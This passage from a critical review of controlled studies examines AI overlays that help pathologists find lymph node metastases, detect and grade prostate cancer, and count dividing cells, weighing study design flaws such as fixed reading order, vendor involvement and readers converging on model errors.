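The pathologists found tumour in 30 more readings with LYDIA, but 18 of those involved only isolated tumour cells, which rarely change treatment. Steiner and colleagues excluded such cells from their scoring of LYNA-assisted readings. For micrometastases alone, the gains were similar, at 7 percentage points with LYDIA and 8 with LYNA.

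The timings are weaker evidence because all four pathologists read the slides without LYDIA first and with it afterwards, and they finished both rounds within four weeks. Practice may therefore explain some of the average saving of 29 seconds. In the LYNA experiment, practice alone saved up to 23 seconds.

### Marked slides against antibody stains

The readers in all these experiments had to decide from H&E slides alone. A hospital that already uses IHC also needs to know how H&E slides with AI overlays compare with IHC slides.

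In *Artificial Intelligence-Aided Diagnosis of Breast Cancer Lymph Node Metastasis on Histologic Slides*, Challa and colleagues (2023) had three pathologists examine 102 sentinel nodes, both on H&E slides marked by Visiopharm's app and on slides stained for cytokeratin. The concordance rate averaged 99% with both methods. The marked slides took an average of 0.6 minutes to review and the stained slides 1.0 minutes. The results suggest that marked slides might replace some staining. The study did not measure how much the marks added, which would require the same pathologists to read unmarked H&E slides.

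Challa and colleagues also ran the app by itself on two other groups of nodes. Among 234 sentinel nodes, it flagged all 46 that contained tumour, including 26 with micrometastases. It also flagged 110 of the 188 clear nodes, mostly because of histiocytes and crushed lymphocytes, which the pathologists recognised easily. Among 258 other lymph nodes, it flagged all 81 with tumour and 38 of the 177 without. Many of these were difficult cases, such as lobular cancers (breast cancers that often spread as scattered single cells) and nodes from patients already treated with chemotherapy.

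A later experiment with Visiopharm's app had a less favourable result. In *AI for pathologists*, Vazzano, Challa and colleagues (2026) tested the app, which was trained on breast and bowel cancer, on 12 types of tumour from 15 organs. Five experienced pathologists and a trainee each read 172 slides three times, at least two weeks apart. They read the H&E slides alone in the first round, with the app's coloured map in the second, and with IHC in the third.

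| | H&E alone | H&E with overlay | H&E with IHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time per slide | 54.7 s | 42.1 s | 26.2 s |
| Median time per slide | 30 s | 19 s | 10 s |
| Sensitivity | 88.7% | 89.1% | 95.4% |
| Specificity | 96.4% | 96.1% | 98.6% |

For the slides with tumour, these percentages correspond to 367, 369 and 395 correct readings out of 414. With the overlay, the pathologists found tumour in two more readings but also gave two more false positives on the tumour-free slides, so the total number of correct diagnoses did not change.

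IHC was better on every measure, but Vazzano and colleagues describe the accuracy of the three methods as comparable because none of the differences was statistically significant. Their test could hardly have found a significant difference. With six readers and a correction for three comparisons, the lowest p value it can give is 0.094, even if every reader does better with one method than with another. They report exactly this value for the difference in sensitivity between IHC and the overlay, so all six readers must have found more tumour with IHC.

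The order of the rounds also favoured the later methods. Practice alone might explain the 12.6 seconds saved with the overlay, and IHC came last, when the readers had already seen every slide twice. Vazzano and colleagues used both IHC and the app's map to set the reference standard, which could have raised the scores of either method.

Marked slides took similar times in the two Visiopharm experiments, 36 seconds in the earlier one and 42 in the later one. The results conflict because stained slides took 60 seconds in the earlier experiment and 26 in the later one. Fixed order may partly explain this difference, as may differences in the tumours and in what the pathologists had to look at. Both experiments started timing when the slide was ready, so the results leave out the cost of the stain and the wait for the laboratory to prepare it.

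### When readers already find everything

In *Deep learning-assisted detection of lymph node metastases in bladder cancer*, Gorczynski, Tarján and Neittaanmäki (2026) asked whether a hospital could build a useful model from its own cases. They trained the model on 66 slides from Sahlgrenska University Hospital in Gothenburg and tested it on 29 others. Two pathologists, each with over ten years of experience, read the test slides without the model's marks and then, two weeks later, with them.

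Both pathologists diagnosed all 29 slides correctly in both rounds, so the marks could not improve their accuracy. The marks do appear to have saved them a lot of time.

| Mean time per slide | Pathologist 1, without → with | Pathologist 2, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tumour-free slides | 49 → 13 s | 108 → 8.7 s |
| 19 slides with metastases | 10.7 → 4 s | 8.9 → 3.7 s |
| All 29 slides | 24 → 7 s | 43 → 5.4 s |

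The model falsely marked small areas on four of the tumour-free slides. Both pathologists were still much faster on those slides in the second round, probably because each slide had at most seven false areas, which they could dismiss quickly.

Practice is unlikely to explain a drop from 108 to 8.7 seconds. But a pathologist who clears a slide in less than nine seconds can't have searched much of the unmarked tissue. That was safe here because the model had marked all 19 slides with metastases, and none of them had only a micrometastasis. With only 19 such slides, the model's true sensitivity could be as low as 82%. The pathologists also timed themselves with a stopwatch and knew when they had the marks, so they may have hurried without meaning to.

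AI overlays do not always save experts much time. *Region‐Based Segmentation of Lymph Node Metastases in Whole‐Slide Images of Colorectal Cancer* describes a bowel cancer pilot in which the median time fell from 15 to 14 seconds for one expert and from 25 to 22 seconds for the other. For small metastases, the median fell by only 2.5 seconds. All of these differences could be due to chance. The experts were already fast, and opening a slide and deciding on a diagnosis takes a few seconds however good the marks are.

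### Why the starting point matters

Percentage-point gains from different experiments are hard to compare because the possible gain depends on how many micrometastases pathologists find without the overlay. A pathologist who finds 83% can gain at most 17 percentage points, while one who finds 38% can gain up to 62. It therefore helps to look at the share of missed slides that pathologists caught with the overlay.

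| Experiment | What the readers had to find | Sensitivity without → with overlay | Reduction in misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steiner and colleagues | Micrometastases | 83% → 91% | 47% |
| Retamero and colleagues (two of three readers) | Metastases of all sizes | 74.5% → 93.5% | 75% |
| Kalykakis and colleagues | Micrometastases | 78% → 85% | 31% |
| Kalykakis and colleagues | Isolated tumour cells | 40% → 70% | 50% |
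| Vazzano and colleagues | Metastases of all sizes | 88.7% → 89.1% | 4% |
| Gorczynski and colleagues | Metastases of all sizes | 100% → 100% | No misses to reduce |

An overlay that always halved the number of misses would raise a reader's sensitivity from 38% to 69%, or from 83% to 91.5%, and would do nothing for a perfect reader. The same software could therefore look indispensable in a test with hurried generalists and pointless in one with unhurried experts. Steiner and colleagues expect larger gains where pathologists have less time, which is plausible, but they did not test it. Their readers spent an average of 106 seconds per slide without the overlay, nearly twice as long as the CAMELYON16 panel.

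An overlay may not help even when readers have room to improve. In the experiment by Vazzano and colleagues, readers missed 11% of the tumour slides. IHC eliminated more than half of those misses, but the overlay eliminated almost none. Either the app had not marked the tumours that the readers missed, or it had marked them and the readers were not convinced. An overlay helps most when it is good at finding the tumours that pathologists tend to miss, and when they recognise those tumours as soon as they see them.

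In Gothenburg, the slower pathologist saved 99 seconds on each tumour-free slide with the overlay and the faster one saved 36, which left their times within five seconds of each other.

### From test slides to patients

Micrometastases are more common in these slide sets than in a hospital, which makes the benefit per slide look larger than it would be there. In the LYNA experiment, 27% of the slides contained micrometastases. Steiner and colleagues assume 5% to 10% for a hospital. At that rate, the same improvement would mean four to eight more micrometastases found per 1,000 slides, some of which would have been found anyway.

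The unusual mix of slides may also change how pathologists read. Two thirds of the slides in the LYNA experiment contained tumour cells, as did about 70% of those in the LYDIA experiment. A pathologist who often finds tumour has good reason to search carefully. Attention may flag more easily in a hospital, where most slides are clear. That could make an overlay more useful, or make pathologists quicker to accept an unmarked slide as clear. Only a trial in routine work, like the one by van Dooijeweert and colleagues, can show which effect is stronger.

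Researchers also tend to leave out slides that would be difficult to handle in practice. Vazzano and colleagues excluded those with artefacts, dead tissue, poor staining or an uncertain diagnosis. Steiner and colleagues rejected substandard slides and rescanned images with large blurred areas. A hospital that scans every slide can therefore expect more false alerts than these studies found. Steiner and colleagues also did not test whether readers would notice other diseases in the node, such as lymphoma.

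None of the experiments had more than six readers. Having them read more slides makes the estimates for those readers more precise but reveals little about other pathologists. Vazzano and colleagues report a p value with 43 zeros after the decimal point for the time saved with the overlay. They could only have obtained it by treating about a thousand readings as independent, although the same six people made all of them. Those six also appear to have co-written the paper.

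Software makers were closely involved in the three experiments in which pathologists clearly found more metastases with an overlay. All nine LYNA authors worked for Google's parent company, Alphabet, and owned its stock. Paige designed the experiment on its own product and employed 11 of the 16 authors. DeepPath staff helped to write the LYDIA paper. Vazzano and colleagues, all of them at a university, found no improvement in accuracy, but they used a different product on a much wider range of tumours, so their result can't show whether the makers' involvement made a difference.

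## Controlled studies of finding and grading prostate cancer

A pathologist reading a prostate biopsy decides whether it contains cancer and, if so, grades it. Researchers have tested AI assistance on both tasks. Further tests can usually settle whether cancer is present, but grading remains a judgement, so grading experiments measure how closely readers agree with other pathologists.

### Three general pathologists with Paige's early software

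Paige ran its first detection experiment with an early version of its prostate software, which put a crosshair on the most suspicious spot of each slide it flagged. *Novel Artificial Intelligence System Increases the Detection of Prostate Cancer* (Raciti, Sue and colleagues, 2020) describes the experiment. Three general pathologists had eight hours to read 304 slides without the software, and read them again with it about four weeks later. They had to call every slide benign or cancerous, and could not request additional stains or a second opinion. The analysis covered 232 of the slides, 93 of them with cancer.

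Average sensitivity rose from 74% without the software to 90% with it. The three pathologists made 279 readings of cancer slides in each round, and missed the cancer in 73 of them without the software and 28 with it. Sensitivity rose most for the smallest tumours, those under 0.6 mm, from 46% to 83%. Specificity fell from 97% to 95%, or from 14 false positives to 20 in 417 readings, which could be due to chance.

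The software alone missed four of the 93 cancers, so a pathologist who accepted its every result would have missed fewer than these three did. In at least 16 of their 28 misses, the software had correctly flagged the slide and the pathologist still called it benign. Nobody had told them how accurate the software was, so they had little reason to defer to it.

The average time per slide fell from 63 seconds without assistance to 55 seconds with it. The assisted round always came second, so practice could explain the entire reduction. In the LYNA experiment, practice saved more time than this.

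A starting sensitivity of 74% is also low. Raciti and colleagues cite published estimates that pathologists miss 1% to 3% of prostate cancers, and occasionally up to 10%. Those estimates come from practice, where a pathologist can order stains and usually has many more cores from the same patient. The review *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology* reports that in November 2021 NICE, the British body that assesses treatments and medical technology, judged the evidence on Paige Prostate to be low to moderate.

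### How the later experiment removed 70% of misses

In Paige's larger experiment, reported in *Clinical Validation of Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Pathology Diagnosis Demonstrates Significant Gains* (Raciti, Sue and colleagues, 2023), pathologists could defer the decision until they had more information instead of reporting cancer or no cancer. The abstract lists 18 pathologists, but the results cover only the 16 who completed the study.

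Each pathologist read 610 slides, of which 420 were benign and 190 contained cancer or ASAP. Paige deliberately included many small cancers, and about half of the cancer slides had a tumour of at most 0.5 mm. In this second-read design, the software displayed its verdict and crosshair immediately after the pathologist made their own diagnosis.

Sensitivity rose from 88.7% to 96.6%, so the share of missed slides fell by 70%, from 11.3% to 3.4%. For one reader, that means missing about 6 of the 190 slides instead of about 21.

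The figure depends on how the study treats deferrals. Raciti and colleagues counted every deferral as correct, reasoning that the stain or second opinion would probably lead to the right diagnosis. Of the 341 wrong readings that changed to ones counted as correct with the software, 74 became correct diagnoses and 267 became deferrals.

The FDA's decision summary on the software shows the same pattern. The agency excluded 83 slides because they came from patients who already had another slide in the set, leaving 171 slides with cancer or ASAP. The table gives the average reader's answers on those slides.

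| Answer | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 129.3 | 137.1 |
| Deferred | 23.8 | 28.5 |
| No cancer | 18.0 | 5.4 |

The average reader missed 18 slides at first, then diagnosed cancer on about 3 of them, deferred 10 or 11 and missed nearly 5 again. Deferring is far better for the patient than wrongly calling a slide benign, but it requires a stain or a colleague's time. Firm diagnoses of cancer rose only from 75.6% to 80.2% of the slides.

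Raciti and colleagues also report a gain in efficiency, because 288 deferrals became correct diagnoses and only 114 correct diagnoses became deferrals. That comparison omits the wrong diagnoses that became deferrals. According to the FDA's figures, the average reader deferred slightly more slides with the software (59.6 of 527) than without it (56.7). The extra deferrals were all on slides with cancer, where further work is most useful.

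### Specificity, specialists and the second look

In the published paper, specificity rose from 97.3% to 98.0%, a small but statistically significant gain. The FDA counted deferrals on benign slides as wrong answers, and by that measure specificity rose from 88.4% to 89.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all 16 readers, the net gain was 60 correct readings of benign slides, 49 of which came from one general pathologist.

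The gain in sensitivity was much more consistent. All 16 readers improved, by 0.6 to 24 percentage points. Large gains by two of the weakest readers raised the mean to 7.3 points, compared with a median of 5.6.

General pathologists gained 8.5 points on average and specialists in urological pathology gained 3.9, but there were only two specialists, so the difference could be chance. Paige suggests that the software can bring general pathologists closer to specialists. The FDA's table supports this for sensitivity, but the software narrowed the gap in unnecessary follow-up much less than the gap in missed cancers. With the software, every general pathologist found at least as many cancers as either specialist did unaided, but the general pathologists still cleared only about 89% of the benign slides, while each specialist had cleared 96% without help.

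The design cannot fully separate the software's effect from that of a second look. Raciti and colleagues point out that the software had classified the slide correctly in all 341 corrected readings. This is good evidence that the software helped, but it classified about 95% of all the slides correctly, so most corrections made by simply looking again would also have agreed with it. Pathologists who know they will see the software's result may also search less carefully the first time, which would lower the unassisted score.

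The fixed order is less of a flaw here than in most studies, because American hospitals that follow the software's instructions will use it in the same order. Paige did not measure reading time in this experiment, but a second look adds time to each slide unless it replaces another check.

Paige funded both experiments and employed most of the people who wrote them up. *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Cancer Diagnosis Improves the Efficiency of Pathologists in Prostatic Biopsies* (Eloy, Marques and colleagues, 2023) reported a different result with more accurate readers. Four pathologists read 105 biopsies, first unaided and later with Paige Prostate. They were already 95% accurate unaided and did not become more accurate with the software.

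The pathologists became more decisive with the software. Paige's summary of the study reports 32.4% fewer diagnoses of ASAP and 39.2% fewer requests for a second opinion. Requests for IHC fell by 24.7% for cancers and 17.3% for other biopsies. The larger experiment did not show these reductions. But the pathologists had seen the biopsies before, which can also make them less likely to ask for help.

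### Grading with the Radboud system

Bulten and colleagues recruited 14 readers, 11 qualified pathologists and three trainees, from 12 laboratories in eight countries. The readers first graded 100 biopsies unaided. In a later round, they graded the same 100 biopsies and 60 new controls with the Radboud system's coloured copy of each biopsy and its suggested grade.

One of the specialists who set the reference standard chose the benign biopsies to include tissue that resembles cancer, such as shrunken or inflamed glands. The cancers in the original 100 were spread evenly over the five Grade Groups. Cancers seen in a hospital are not spread this evenly, and an even spread tends to raise kappa.

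The table gives the median kappa of the readers and the kappa of the model alone.

| Biopsies | Readers without overlay | Readers with overlay | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 read both ways | 0.799 | 0.872 | 0.854 |
| 60 controls | Not read | 0.910 | 0.905 |
| 87 from an external collection | 0.733 | 0.786 | 0.748 |

On the 100 biopsies read with and without the overlay, the overlay reduced the distance from perfect agreement by 36%, from 0.201 to 0.128. If the overlay made no difference, a change this large would occur about 2% of the time.

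Ten of the 14 readers scored below the model when unaided, and nine of those ten improved with assistance. None of the four who had scored above the model improved, although no reader's kappa fell by more than 0.013. Some of this pattern would appear without any software, because a reader who does badly in one round tends to do better in the next. But the best readers' scores hardly changed, so chance probably explains little of the pattern.

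With the overlay, the median reader also scored 0.018 higher than the model. Bulten and colleagues see this as a sign that pathologists and software together can outperform either alone, but the margin was small, and five readers still matched the reference standard less closely than the model did.

The external biopsies came from Imagebase, a collection that international experts in prostate pathology had graded independently. They were a harder test because the Radboud team used the model without adjusting it to the new laboratory or scanners. Twelve of the original readers took part, and all but one improved. All 87 biopsies contained cancer, so the result mostly reflects grading, whereas the scores on the other biopsies also depend on telling cancer from benign tissue.

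The experts' average agreement with one another was 0.819, so the overlay closed more than half the gap between the readers' unaided level and that of the experts. It did this even though the model was barely better than the unaided readers. This is possible when readers and model make different mistakes, because each can then correct some of the other's.

### Control biopsies and the fixed order

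Because the unaided round came first, the readers might have improved by remembering the biopsies or through practice. The 60 controls, which the readers had never seen, address the first possibility. Kappa was higher on the controls (0.910) than on the biopsies the readers had seen before (0.872), which is evidence against memory as the explanation for the gain.

However, the model also did better on the new control biopsies, which suggests that they were easier. The readers outscored the model by 0.018 on the familiar biopsies but by only 0.005 on the controls. Nobody graded the controls unaided, so they can't be used to measure how much the overlay helped.

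The controls also cannot rule out practice, which would improve the grading of old and new biopsies alike. Bulten and colleagues offer two other arguments against practice as the explanation. First, three readers thought they had improved because they were more used to the viewer, and the gain remained when the researchers excluded them. Second, the overlay also helped on the external biopsies six months later, when the readers already knew the task. The second argument is fairly strong against practice, but the external readings also had a fixed order, with only two weeks between them, so memory is again a possible explanation.

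*Evaluation of the Use of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Pathologist Assessment* (Steiner, Nagpal and colleagues, 2020) reports a Google experiment in which 20 general pathologists graded 240 biopsies with and without an AI tool. The researchers randomly divided the pathologists into two groups. One group used the tool on each biopsy while the other graded it without the tool, and the groups switched every ten biopsies. After at least four weeks, each pathologist read the biopsies again, using the tool only on those they had first graded without it.

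The pathologists matched the Grade Group chosen by most of a specialist panel in 69.7% of unassisted readings and 75.3% of assisted ones. For Grade Group 1 biopsies, agreement rose from 72.3% to 78.5%. The crossover design rules out practice and memory as explanations for the gains. Disagreements fell by a little under a fifth, but about a quarter of the assisted grades still differed from the panel majority. Exact agreement treats near misses and large errors alike, so these percentages are not comparable with kappa.

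Specialists may also benefit from help with grading. Hannah Murphy, writing for Health Imaging, describes an experiment in which three academic urological pathologists examined slides by hand and then with an AI platform. Their accuracy in grading and measuring cancer rose from 84% to 90.1%. However, the assisted reading again came second, and three readers is a very small sample.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

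Some of the newest studies compare models with unassisted pathologists, who don't see the models' marks. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* (2026) compared a model with 11 such pathologists on 150 slides. The model flagged all 109 cancers, while the pathologists' consensus missed two. The model correctly classified 38 of the 41 benign slides, and the consensus 39. The tool can also mark Gleason patterns in colour for pathologists, but this comparison didn't test whether the markings improve their grading.

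*Modern integrative prostate cancer diagnostics* (Grobholz, Burn and Prause, 2025) describes a benchmark of 113 biopsy slides from seven sources, chosen to include different scanners, stains and flaws. Kappa ranged from 0.777 to 0.916 between pairs of expert pathologists and from 0.617 to 0.900 for the algorithms. The algorithms were particularly good at finding tumour, while the pathologists were better at recognising benign tissue. A pathologist could therefore benefit from an overlay, provided that they keep rejecting its false alerts.

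The weakest algorithms, however, scored well below every pair of experts. Bulten and colleagues found benefits with a model that was better than most of its users, and a hospital can't assume the same benefits from a product that has not been compared with its own pathologists.

### When readers become more alike

The overlay also made the readers in the Radboud experiment agree more with one another. The median kappa between pairs of readers rose from 0.737 to 0.859, a larger increase than the 0.073 rise in their agreement with the reference standard.

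More consistent grading is valuable in itself, because a man's treatment should not depend on which pathologist reads his biopsy. But pathologists can agree more either because each gets closer to the right grade or because they all move towards the model's grade. In the invented example below, five pathologists read a biopsy that the model places in Grade Group 2.

| | Without overlay | With overlay |
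|---|---|---|
| Grade Groups chosen | 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Wrong answers if the right grade is 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong answers if the right grade is 3 | 3 | 5 |

Agreement becomes perfect whether the model is right or wrong. The overlay has either corrected two mistakes or led two readers to abandon the right answer, with no disagreement left to reveal the error.

Shared mistakes also weaken second opinions. If two pathologists each misgrade 20% of biopsies independently, both will be wrong on 4%. Suppose an overlay cuts each pathologist's error rate to 12%, but 10 of those 12 percentage points are model mistakes that both accept. Both would then be wrong on at least 10% of biopsies, even though each is more accurate than before. Real pathologists' mistakes already overlap because some biopsies are difficult for everyone, so the actual increase in shared errors would be smaller.

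Checking one AI product against another may not reveal an error. Grobholz and colleagues show a tumour with comedonecrosis (dead tissue inside the cancerous glands), which makes those glands Gleason pattern 5. Two commercial systems missed the comedonecrosis and labelled the area pattern 4, so a pathologist who followed either one would have graded the cancer too low.

The readers' median score in the Radboud experiment exceeded the model's, so they did not simply copy it. Their gain on the external biopsies is also evidence of real improvement, because the experts who graded those biopsies had no connection with the model. But these results are averages over whole sets of biopsies. To separate correction from copying, researchers would have to take the biopsies where the model disagreed with the reference standard and count how many readers changed a grade that matched the standard to the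 model's grade.

### When the right grade is itself an opinion

Even that count would be hard to interpret, because experts decide the reference grade for a difficult biopsy. The three specialists in the Radboud experiment agreed closely from the start, with a kappa of 0.925. When they disagreed, the one furthest from the others graded the biopsy again after seeing the other two grades, so the final agreement came partly from the procedure. If two specialists chose Grade Group 2 and the third changed to match them, a reader who moves from 3 to 2 because of the model counts as improved, though the same change might have counted as a mistake with three other specialists.

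Imagebase's expert panel reached a consensus on only 50 of its biopsies. The others have no consensus grade, so readers can improve on them only by moving closer to the average expert.

Models do much better on biopsies where pathologists agree. In *An international multi-institutional validation study of the algorithm for prostate cancer detection* (2023), a model had kappas of 0.77 and 0.72 on two sets of biopsies, within the range of the individual pathologists. On the biopsies where the pathologists reached a consensus, its kappas were 0.903 and 0.855. Most of the model's apparent errors may therefore be on biopsies where the right answer is uncertain, which are also the ones where a pathologist is most likely to want advice.

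Pattern 4 is the main source of disagreement. Grobholz and colleagues cite a study of 6,185 images in which pathologists typically estimated areas of pattern 4 at about half their measured size. A model that measures these areas more accurately could lead pathologists to change a score from 3 + 4 to 4 + 3, which raises the grade from Grade Group 2 to 3. The new grade might describe the tissue better but still mislead doctors about the patient's risk, because the known risk of each Grade Group comes from patients whom pathologists graded by eye.

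This problem also affects detection, but less. In Paige's 2023 experiment, specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York hospital, made the reference diagnoses for all the slides, and the software had been trained on the same hospital's reports. That hardly matters for an obvious cancer. For a few doubtful glands, however, the software may partly reproduce that hospital's diagnostic habits, and readers who adopted those habits would be scored as more accurate.

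A better test of a grade is whether it predicts what happens to the patient, but Bulten and colleagues do not establish whether assisted grades do so more accurately. To find out, researchers would have to follow men for years, and the grade affects their treatment. If a higher grade leads to surgery, nobody can observe how the cancer would have behaved without surgery.

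## Controlled studies of counting dividing cells

Pathologists often get different mitotic counts for the same tumour because they choose different areas, overlook dividing cells or disagree about which cells are dividing. Even when they count in the same area, their totals can differ by a factor of 1.5 to 3.3, according to earlier research cited in *Computer-assisted mitotic count using a deep learning–based algorithm improves interobserver reproducibility* (Bertram, Aubreville and colleagues, 2021).

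Besides suggesting an area and boxing candidate cells, software can show a score beside each box as a second opinion on doubtful cells.

### Finding the busiest area

Aubreville and colleagues tested the choice of area separately from the counting. Eight veterinary pathologists, three of them still in training, placed a standard 2.37 mm² frame on each of the 32 dog tumours, with no time limit. The researchers then looked up how many labelled dividing cells lay inside each frame, so the pathologists' skill at recognising cells did not affect the result.

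Several algorithms did the same task, and on every tumour the areas they chose had more dividing cells on average than the pathologists' areas. The best algorithm first finds candidate cells and then checks each one with a second model. It chose the area with the most dividing cells on 16 tumours, and a pathologist chose a better area than it did on only five.

The grading scheme recommends looking where tumour cells are densely packed. The pathologists did this in three tumours that the researchers examined closely, but the dividing cells were unevenly spread within the dense tissue. In one of the three, nobody found the hot spot, and the best of the eight chosen areas had at most half as many dividing cells as an area found by an algorithm. On six borderline tumours, at least one pathologist chose an area with fewer than seven dividing cells, which would make a high-grade tumour look low-grade.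 The qualified pathologists did not do significantly better than the trainees.

The task suited the algorithms because they can check every possible position of the frame. They were also trained on other slides from the same collection, made with the same stain and scanner. When the researchers trained the best algorithm only on small areas of each slide, it did worse and misclassified damaged cells at the edge of the tissue as dividing cells.

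### Three levels of help

Bertram and colleagues had 23 veterinary pathologists count dividing cells three times in each of 50 skin mast cell tumours from dogs. In the first round, the pathologists chose which area to count and had no help from software. In the second, they had to count the area where the software had detected the most dividing cells. In the third, the software showed the same area with dark green boxes around cells it classified as dividing and light green boxes around look-alikes, each with a confidence score. The light green boxes were there so that pathologists could count dividing cells the software had rejected. In every round, the pathologists had to click on each cell they wanted to count.

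The reference standard came from an antibody against phosphohistone H3, a protein marker found mostly in dividing cells. The researchers washed the H&E dyes out of each slide and applied the antibody to the same slice, so the two images showed the same cells. One of the researchers used both images to label the dividing cells, because the antibody misses some cells in the last phase of division. The method worked for 40 of the 50 tumours.

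Studies of cell detection usually report the F1-score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of counted cells that are dividing. Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of dividing cells that the reader counted. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). If an area contains 16 dividing cells and a reader counts ten cells, eight of them correctly, precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.62, which is slightly closer to the lower value than their simple average of 0.65. Specificity would be of little use because any reader would correctly ignore almost all the cells on a slide.

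| | No help | Area chosen | Area chosen and cells marked | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean count per tumour | 33.5 | 51.9 | 59.6 | 61.3 |
| Agreement between readers (ICC) | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.92 | – |
| Precision | – | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Recall | – | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| F1 | – | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

With the area already fixed, the marked cells raised F1 from 0.68 to 0.79. The first round has no F1 score because each pathologist counted in a different area.

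Nearly all of that gain came from finding more dividing cells. Across all readers, missed cells fell by 38%, from 23,107 to 14,256. False positives fell only slightly, from 10,981 to 10,582, and 14 of the 23 pathologists had more of them with the marks than without. If only the false positives had changed, F1 would have risen by about 0.003.

The choice of area accounted for about 70% of the total increase in the count, and the marked cells for the rest. Pathologists sometimes counted more cells in the area they chose than in the one the software chose. The researchers could check 151 of these cases with the antibody, and the pathologist's area actually contained more dividing cells in only one of them.

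The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) measures how closely different readers' counts of the same tumour agree, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Some of the rise in ICC came from the study design, because readers who must all count in one area will agree more even if the area is badly chosen. The scores beside the boxes may also have made readers more likely to agree with the software. In a survey after the third round, 20 of 21 pathologists said that the scores had consciously influenced them, mostly on cells they were unsure about.

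The order of the rounds was fixed, with as little as three days between them. Bertram and colleagues think memory had little effect, since each pathologist had marked thousands of cells. The effect of practice is harder to rule out, because in the third round the pathologists searched the same areas they had just searched in the second.

### Accuracy around a cut-off

Dogs with this tumour have a worse outlook if the count is five or more. Bertram and colleagues checked how often each reader's count fell on the correct side of that cut-off. Accuracy rose from 76% without help to 87% with the chosen area and 92% with the marked cells.

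Those figures look less impressive given that 36 of the 40 tumours were at or above the cut-off by the antibody count. A reader who put every tumour in the high group would have been right 90% of the time, so the separate results for each group are more informative.

| Dividing cells by antibody | Tumours | No help | Area chosen | Area chosen and cells marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 4 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
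| 5–9 | 7 | 32% | 70% | 83% |
| 10–24 | 8 | 63% | 89% | 99.5% |
| 25–49 | 6 | 86% | 94% | 99% |
| 50 or more | 15 | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Pathologists counted more dividing cells with the software's help. The higher counts corrected many readings of tumours just above the cut-off, which unaided pathologists usually got wrong, but made readings of low-count tumours less accurate. The set included only four low-count tumours, too few to measure that harm, and such tumours are more common in practice than in this set.

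The software alone was right for 95% of the tumours, and only two assisted pathologists exceeded its F1-score, both slightly. On these slides, a pathologist's review therefore made the results a little less accurate on average. The software had an advantage because the slides came from the laboratory that supplied its training data. The researchers had also already removed the slides on which it chose an area outside the tumour.

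### More true cells and sometimes more false ones

In *Accuracy and efficiency of an artificial intelligence tool when counting breast mitoses*, Pantanowitz, Hartman and colleagues (2020) tested a tool that only marked cells, using green boxes, in human breast cancer. Twelve readers in Pittsburgh and twelve in Seoul counted dividing cells in 140 high-power fields that the researchers had selected. Each reader saw the fields with and without the boxes, at least four weeks apart, and half started with the boxes. A cell counted as dividing if at least four of seven other pathologists had labelled it as such.

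The table gives totals for each group of readers, without and then with the boxes.

| Readers | Dividing cells found | False cells | Median time per field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 second-year residents | 749 → 1,003 | 509 → 414 | 38 → 26 s |
| 4 third-year residents | 1,135 → 1,208 | 861 → 539 | 39 → 30 s |
| 4 fourth-year residents | 793 → 1,149 | 525 → 642 | 22 → 29.5 s |
| 6 fellows | 1,524 → 1,659 | 751 → 611 | 44 → 16 s |
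| 6 qualified pathologists | 1,395 → 1,647 | 941 → 693 | 33 → 30 s |
| All 24 | 5,596 → 6,666 | 3,587 → 2,899 | 36 → 26 s |

F1 rose from 0.61 to 0.71, about as much as in the dog study. With the boxes, 21 of the 24 readers found more dividing cells, but only 13 made fewer false counts. The total number of false counts still fell by 19%, mainly because six readers each made at least 100 fewer. For most of the others, the boxes helped more with finding dividing cells than with rejecting look-alikes.

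Under the majority vote, a reader was also marked wrong for counting a dividing cell that only three of the seven pathologists had recognised. Bertram and colleagues argue that such votes tend to keep the obvious cells and leave out difficult ones that an antibody would confirm. A reader could therefore seem more precise just by judging cells more as the majority did, and the software had learned that way of judging from pathologists at the same two hospitals. Some of the authors worked for Lunit, the South Korean company that supplied the software.

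The median time fell by 28%, and the crossover design makes practice an unlikely explanation. The saving varied greatly between groups, with fellows saving 28 seconds per field but qualified pathologists only three. Fourth-year residents became slower. Without the boxes, they had been the fastest readers and had missed almost half of the dividing cells, so they may have spent the extra time checking cells they would otherwise have passed over.

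These times cover only the counting. The researchers had already chosen the area for the readers, a step that can take longer than the counting. Bertram and colleagues did not time their pathologists, but the pathologists reported saving an enormous amount of time when they no longer had to look for the hot spot. The software took an average of nearly four minutes per slide, but a laboratory can run it before the pathologist opens the image.

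### Readers who could choose their own area

In *Evaluating AI-Based Mitosis Detection for Breast Carcinoma in Digital Pathology*, Simmat, Guichard and colleagues (2025) let readers search the entire slide and ignore the software's suggestions, whereas readers in the other two counting experiments had to accept the area they were given. The software marked suspected dividing cells and showed where they were most concentrated. Two junior pathologists scored 50 breast cancers from Bicêtre Hospital near Paris, half with the software and half without it, and swapped the two halves after four weeks.

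Breast cancer grading turns the count of dividing cells into a mitotic score of 1, 2 or 3. Three experts agreed on the correct score for each of the 50 slides, after disagreeing at first on 17. With the software, the first reader's accuracy rose from 62% to 76% and the second's from 64% to 78%, so each scored seven more slides correctly.

All of the net gain came from tumours that the experts had scored 2 or 3. For these, the two readers' combined number of correct scores rose from 8 to 22 out of 42. For tumours the experts had scored 1, 55 of 58 readings were correct under both conditions. The readers changed only 18 scores in total, so at most two correct scores can have become wrong.

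The software was a weak detector. In an earlier test, it found 43.8% of the labelled dividing cells, and only 27.6% of its marks were correct. Its F1 score was 0.34, compared with 0.83 for the software in the dog study, although the two were tested against different reference standards. A detector that misses half of the dividing cells can still identify the right area if its mistakes are spread fairly evenly over the tumour. The readers could also delete false marks in a side panel, and the software then recalculated the hot spots.

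The results fit this explanation. The two readers' counting areas overlapped on 44% of slides without the software and 60% with it. Although the readers were free to look elsewhere, the share of slides on which their counting area overlapped a hot spot suggested by the software rose from 46% to 80% for one reader and from 62% to 90% for the other.

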